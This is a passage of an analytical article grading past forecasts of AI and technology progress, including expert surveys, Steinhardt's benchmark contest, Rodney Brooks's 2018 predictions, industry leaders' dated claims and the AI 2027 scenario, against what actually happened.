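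| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | None | Robots in demonstrations have been slower |
| Write readable Python code for simple algorithms | 2024 | 2021: OpenAI's Codex | Its training data contained many examples |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets a high grade and passes a plagiarism detector | 2026 | 2022–23: ChatGPT and GPT-4 | Whether detectors of AI-written text count |
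| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | 2025: a DeepSeek model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems; the best student had 90 | It used a past contest, and DeepSeek arranged the marking |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 2049 | None | Still open |

Coding and essay writing arrived about three years early, and the Putnam result about 25 years early. Only laundry is clearly late. But a task predicted for 2050 can't be late yet, so for now the distant forecasts can only be proved wrong by tasks arriving early.

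The definition of "feasible" also makes it hard to prove that a milestone arrived late. A working system shows that a task was feasible by that date, but the lack of one may only mean that no laboratory tried. DeepMind largely moved on from StarCraft after 2019, so nobody knows whether a version of its system that played from screen images could have beaten the best players by 2022.

### Steinhardt's forecasting contest

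In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, had professional forecasters predict the best scores AI systems would reach by the end of June 2022 on four benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI systems).

| Benchmark | Forecast | Actual best score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition mathematics problems | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
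| Recognizing actions in short videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognizing images altered to fool the program | 70.4% | 66.6% |

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses the MATH and MMLU results as evidence that AI has consistently surprised experts for over a decade. The other two results don't fit that claim as well, because the video forecast was nearly right and the forecast for altered images was too high.

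The MATH forecast had the largest error. The best published score in 2021 was about 7%, and the forecasters didn't expect 50% until around 2025. Google published its Minerva model, which scored 50.3%, in the last two days before the deadline. If Google had published it a week later, the best published score at the deadline would still have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have seemed slightly too optimistic. When progress comes in jumps, how accurate a forecast for a fixed date looks can depend on when one company publishes its results.

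Forecasters underestimated progress again in the second round, which ended in June 2023. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that experts did even worse than the forecasters. Steinhardt is more hopeful in *AI forecasting two years in*. He distinguishes experts' formal predictions from their informal remarks, and thinks experts may forecast accurately with some training and the right incentives.

### The Mathematical Olympiad and other tests

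The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger exercise in 2022 with 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the exercise's 172 questions that have been settled. The table shows the average probability each group gave to the AI results that occurred.

| Result | Experts in the field | Superforecasters |
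|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The median expert expected the Olympiad gold in 2030 and the median superforecaster in 2035, so their forecasts were five and ten years too late. The same improvements in language models raised all four results, so these four misses are not independent.

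*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 of 42 points in 2024, earning a silver medal and falling one point short of gold. But experts had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems computed for days. In 2025 another DeepMind system scored 35, enough for a certified gold. It worked from the ordinary text of the problems and finished within the students' time limit.

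A much rougher forecast did better than the institute's panel. In 2020 the AI researcher Christian Szegedy noted that computers had overtaken people at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s, and extrapolated that they would be better than people at proving theorems by 2030. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that mathematicians took this as a joke because it rested on only two data points, but now calls the date conservative.

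Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple baselines, "nothing changes" and "the trend continues". Those baselines did well because many questions were about unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. They would have done badly on the AI tests. On the ARC-AGI puzzle test, language models rose from 0% in 2020 to 5% in 2024, then OpenAI's o3 scored about 76% at the end of that year.

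The Forecasting Research Institute also found that superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate overall, although the experts did much better on AI. A good general record therefore doesn't guarantee good forecasts about AI. Using a newer panel, the institute concluded in 2026 that recent test results suggest the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

Companies' first reports of high scores need checking too. *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites a jump from 2% to 25% on FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, within months of its release in November 2024. The 25% was OpenAI's own figure for its o3 model, and OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems. When the research group Epoch AI tested the public version of o3, the model scored about 10%, which was still five times the previous best.

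### Rodney Brooks's predictions of 2018

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company iRobot, has published one of the most carefully maintained records of predictions about use in the world. He made his predictions on 1 January 2018 and promised to review them every year until 2050, when he will be 95. Brooks uses three labels:

- **NET** ("no earlier than") means that the event won't happen before the named year.
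- **BY** means that it will happen by the named year.
- **NIML** ("not in my lifetime") means that it won't happen before 2050.

Some of Brooks's predictions have both a NET ("no earlier than") date and a BY date, which together form a window. A prediction with only a NET date can fail only if the event happens before that date, so an invention that never arrives counts as a success for Brooks.

| Prediction | Date | What has happened |
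|---|---|---|
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | NET 2023, BY 2027 | Large language models, in Brooks's view, in 2023 |
| A conversational agent with long-term context, in use | 2025 | Not yet, in his view |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | NET 2028 | Waymo was in 14 US cities by September 2026 |
| Driverless taxis with free choice of pick-up and drop-off in one major US city | NET 2032 | Something very similar in San Francisco by 2024 |
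| Electric cars reach 30% of US sales | NET 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 |
| A robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks | NET 2028 | No solid demonstration of even one task |
| Tourist flights to the edge of space more than once a week | NET 2022, BY 2026 | No |

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judges that his predictions have held up pretty well but were slightly too optimistic overall. In mid-2026, he graded seven more before their dates arrived, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026). He counted six "no earlier than" predictions as correct because the events weren't going to happen before the dates he gave. He got the seventh wrong, a prediction that space tourism would reach a milestone by a given date.

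Brooks's predictions were useful because they contradicted confident people, even though it is easy to be right by predicting that things won't happen. He has collected twenty predictions about self-driving cars that major executives made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and none had come true. Readers who believed Brooks in 2018 would have been much better informed than those who believed the executives.

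Brooks based his predictions on how developed each technology already was. He expected that inventions nobody had demonstrated were a long way off, and that those with only prototypes were nearly as far. He thought improvements to products already in wide use might come sooner, if people wanted them. Even this method can be too optimistic. Brooks admits it would have led him to predict that everyone would be using IPv6, a new addressing system for the internet, by about 2010. At the end of 2017, IPv6's share of internet traffic ranged from under 2% to just over 20%, depending on the kind of traffic.

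The electric-car prediction shows the same problem. In 2018 Brooks called electric cars easy to build because most of the car already existed. He predicted that they would reach 30% of sales in 2027, which some readers thought was far too late. He now thinks that date was wildly optimistic for the United States.

Brooks's most disputable verdict is on driverless taxis. In San Francisco, passengers can hail a Waymo that looks and feels like the service he had ruled out until 2032. He labels this "hemming and hawing", meaning that it appears to have happened but isn't what companies had promised, because Waymo's staff can give a stuck car instructions remotely. During a power cut in December 2025, so many cars sent requests for help at dark traffic lights that they blocked junctions.

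This difference affects the cost of running a taxi company, but it matters much less to a passenger. By a passenger's standard, Brooks was eight years too pessimistic. He would also have been wrong about the first driverless taxi service with fixed stops, which he predicted for no earlier than 2022 in his original post and no earlier than 2021 in his later tables. Waymo's Phoenix service opened in 2020.

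The "next big thing" is doubtful for another reason. Brooks predicted something beyond deep learning, which means training neural networks with many layers. But he explains in his own scorecard that large language models are built from such networks, with many more layers, so on a literal reading they are a success for deep learning. He was right that something important would emerge from papers already published, and he says he was lucky with the date.

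Brooks was arguably too hard on himself about the conversational agent. He says it lacks a memory beyond the text it is processing, but OpenAI gave ChatGPT a way to save facts between conversations in 2024. He wants much more than that, including a coherent understanding of how people's lives change from day to day, but his original wording doesn't clearly require this.

He also left some predictions out. In 2018 he nearly predicted that Bitcoin, then above $12,000, would fall to $200, but decided he knew too little about the subject. The decision was sensible, but it also kept a wrong prediction out of his score.

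### Dated claims from AI companies and their supporters

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. He didn't specify whose code he meant, or how to count a line that an AI drafts and a programmer rewrites. In September 2025, six months later, AI was not writing 90% of code across the software industry as a whole.

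The claim came closest to being true at Anthropic. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the company reported that its Claude models wrote over 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This suggests even Anthropic hadn't reached "essentially all" two months after the second deadline. Amodei correctly predicted a very large change but expected it too soon. A ±30% window would have added less than two months to his six-month forecast.

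*2025 in AI predictions* grades several other claims. Elon Musk had said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025, which the review calls mostly false, though hard to judge because AI's abilities are so uneven. The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025. He defined AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems as competently as he could in a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs. This definition made the claim unusually easy to grade, and it was false. Another forecaster gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous mathematical questions, in 2025, but none did.

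Anthropic's most ambitious forecast, of "powerful AI" by early 2027, isn't due yet. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in 2025, gives the company some credit for making a dated prediction but puts the chance that it comes true at around 6%. It also says that intermediate predictions from Anthropic would have helped readers tell sooner whether the forecast was on course.

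### Altman's "The Gentle Singularity"

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, included a three-year schedule in his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity". He wrote that 2025 "has seen" the arrival of agents that can do real cognitive work, that 2026 "will likely see" systems that can figure out novel insights, and that 2027 "may see" robots that can do tasks in the real world.

The first entry was true, but Altman was describing the present, since AI agents were already writing substantial amounts of code when he published the essay.

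The 2026 entry is the only real forecast of the three whose date has arrived, and it has come true at least in mathematics. *Calabi-Yau at 50* reports a general feeling among mathematicians that AI's reasoning ability changed fundamentally during the previous eight or nine months. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with computer-checked proofs, and warned that the others could contain errors. Altman's wording doesn't require new insights in other sciences or systems that choose worthwhile questions themselves, though a strict grader might ask for either.

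The 2027 entry can hardly be wrong, because it uses the word "may" and industrial robots have done tasks in the real world since the 1960s. Brooks has made a more definite and more pessimistic prediction, that the dexterity of robots in actual use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. Both predictions could be right, because a robot can carry boxes without dexterous hands.

### Grading "AI 2027"

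The scenario *AI 2027* contains far more predictions to check. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In August, Lifland and colleagues raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%, and used 75% to calculate new dates.

A pace of 75% doesn't mean that 75% of the predictions came true. It means that reality takes longer to cover the same ground:

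actual waiting time = waiting time in the scenario ÷ pace.

Suppose the scenario puts an event in December 2026, twenty months after the scenario's publication in April 2025. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the event would arrive after about 27 months, in July 2027. At 60%, it would arrive after about 33 months, in January 2028. These dates match the mid-2027 and early 2028 dates that Lifland and colleagues give for an AI that can replace a company's human programmers.

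The overall figure combines very different results:

- **Coding test.** The authors expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, or about a fifth of the expected gain.
- **Revenue.** They expected OpenAI's annualized revenue to be $18 billion at the end of 2025, and it was about $20 billion.
- **Valuation.** In the scenario, the leading company was worth $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI reached that value in October.
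- **Length of coding tasks.** Progress was at 104% of the pace of a central run of the authors' model, but at 66% of the curve they had originally published, which contained an error.

The average depends on how the authors group these results. Seven of the fifteen individual predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Across all fifteen, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%. The authors preferred to average by category, so that computing power didn't dominate, and got 58–66%. Both choices are defensible, but they imply different delays.

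The August grading covered a different set of predictions, so the rise from 65% to 75% doesn't prove that progress accelerated. It left out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, where progress on the coding test had fallen short, and the computing predictions for late 2025. It also split the estimate of how much AI speeds up research into separate figures for public and internal systems.

That estimate was the hardest to grade. The authors lowered their view of how much AI had been speeding up research when the scenario began, after a METR trial found that experienced programmers worked more slowly with early-2025 AI tools. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project said its revised estimate for late 2025 was about what it had originally assumed for the start of that year. One of the graders wrote in a comment on Second Thoughts that the item's very low mark, 17%, came mostly from that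 correction rather than from slow growth.

The authors also judged most of their descriptive predictions to be on schedule. They admit that some were easy, such as the prediction that companies would write documents setting out how their models should behave, which companies already did in April 2025. Others were wrong. The scenario gave the leading American company a lead of three to nine months, but the authors estimated the real lead at zero to two months. The scenario also predicted that China would consolidate its AI projects under the state in mid-2026, but there was no sign of this by August.

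The authors deserve credit for publishing predictions that others can check, along with a spreadsheet of the results. But they chose the measures, estimated several of the values and decided how to average them, so an outside grader could reach a different figure from the same evidence. A steady pace also gives little evidence about whether AI will begin to speed up its own development dramatically in 2027, which is the scenario's main claim. The authors expected that it would be hard to be highly confident by the end of 2026 whether this would happen.

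### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025 Altman said OpenAI's internal goals were to have an automated AI research "intern" by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. He added that the company might completely fail to reach them. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI said that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first goal.

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI defines the intern as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that took the agents four to eight hours. This doesn't contradict the definition, which allows human direction without limiting how much. But a researcher who corrects a system every ten minutes, rather than once a day, may be doing most of the work.

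OpenAI set the goal, defined it and took the measurements, so it could have met its deadline by building a better system, choosing a modest definition, or both. To tell these apart, an outside group would need a fixed set of research tasks, a limit on human help and a required success rate, all agreed before the deadline. These rules would be even more useful for the 2028 goal, because "fully automated" could mean anything from running experiments unaided to deciding what the company should study.

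### Do tests fall early and deployments run late?

Comparing different forecasters can exaggerate this pattern. The people who forecast test scores were often cautious academics and superforecasters, while many of the people who forecast driverless cars were selling them. Waymo's service in San Francisco arrived years later than the executives predicted, but eight years earlier than Brooks predicted.

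A fairer check is to compare the same people's forecasts on both kinds of question. Forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel support the pattern to some extent, because its members underestimated AI test scores but overestimated progress in green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters also expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. However, these forecasts concern different technologies, so they can't show that AI itself spreads more slowly than it improves.

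Forecasts for AI in 2025 were too high on one measure and too low on another. According to the AI Futures Project, respondents to a survey expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, to be 88% by the end of the year, but it was 81%. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two. *AI 2027* made both errors too, though its error on revenue was smaller.

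The low coding scores may partly reflect faults in the test. When OpenAI audited 138 of the test's 500 problems in February 2026, it found that at least 59% had flawed checks that reject correct solutions. That is about 16% of the whole test, so a system could lose many points for reasons unrelated to its ability. The forecasters may also have overcorrected after watching several years of surprising results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* suggests that forecasters as a whole shouldn't change their views much because of this overshoot.

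Revenue isn't always ahead of forecasts either. *Situational Awareness*, a widely read series of essays from 2024, projected AI revenue of about $100 billion a year by 2026. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) does not count this as a success, because even the most generous estimate that spring was around $60 billion. Whether revenue has arrived early or late therefore depends on the forecast, though it grew very quickly by ordinary standards.

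AI systems also tend to master benchmarks quickly because of how people choose them. Researchers design a test to be hard for current systems but not hopeless, and companies then work to raise their scores on it. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best systems get nearly everything right. They also warn that test questions leak into training data. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the best model's score rose from 39% in late 2023 to above the experts' 65–74% within about a year. Tests that resemble paid work have been harder. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that when professionals compared finished pieces of work from 44 occupations in 2025, they rated the best model's output as equal to or better than a human expert's in just under half of cases.

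How a product reaches its users explains the exceptions better than whether a milestone measures test performance or use. AI companies could sell chatbots and coding tools over the internet, so their revenue could grow within months. Electric cars and robots for elderly people face the same kinds of delay as other physical technology. Folding laundry, which is also a physical task, is late even though it tests skill rather than adoption.

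Physical technology can still spread faster than expected when it already works. SpaceX had launched its Falcon 9 rocket 46 times when Brooks made his predictions and 582 times eight years later, so the total grew by about 38% a year. Brooks says he didn't foresee this. SpaceX already had a reliable rocket, and it was its own customer for about half the launches, mostly to put up its Starlink internet satellites, so it didn't have to wait for demand from other companies.
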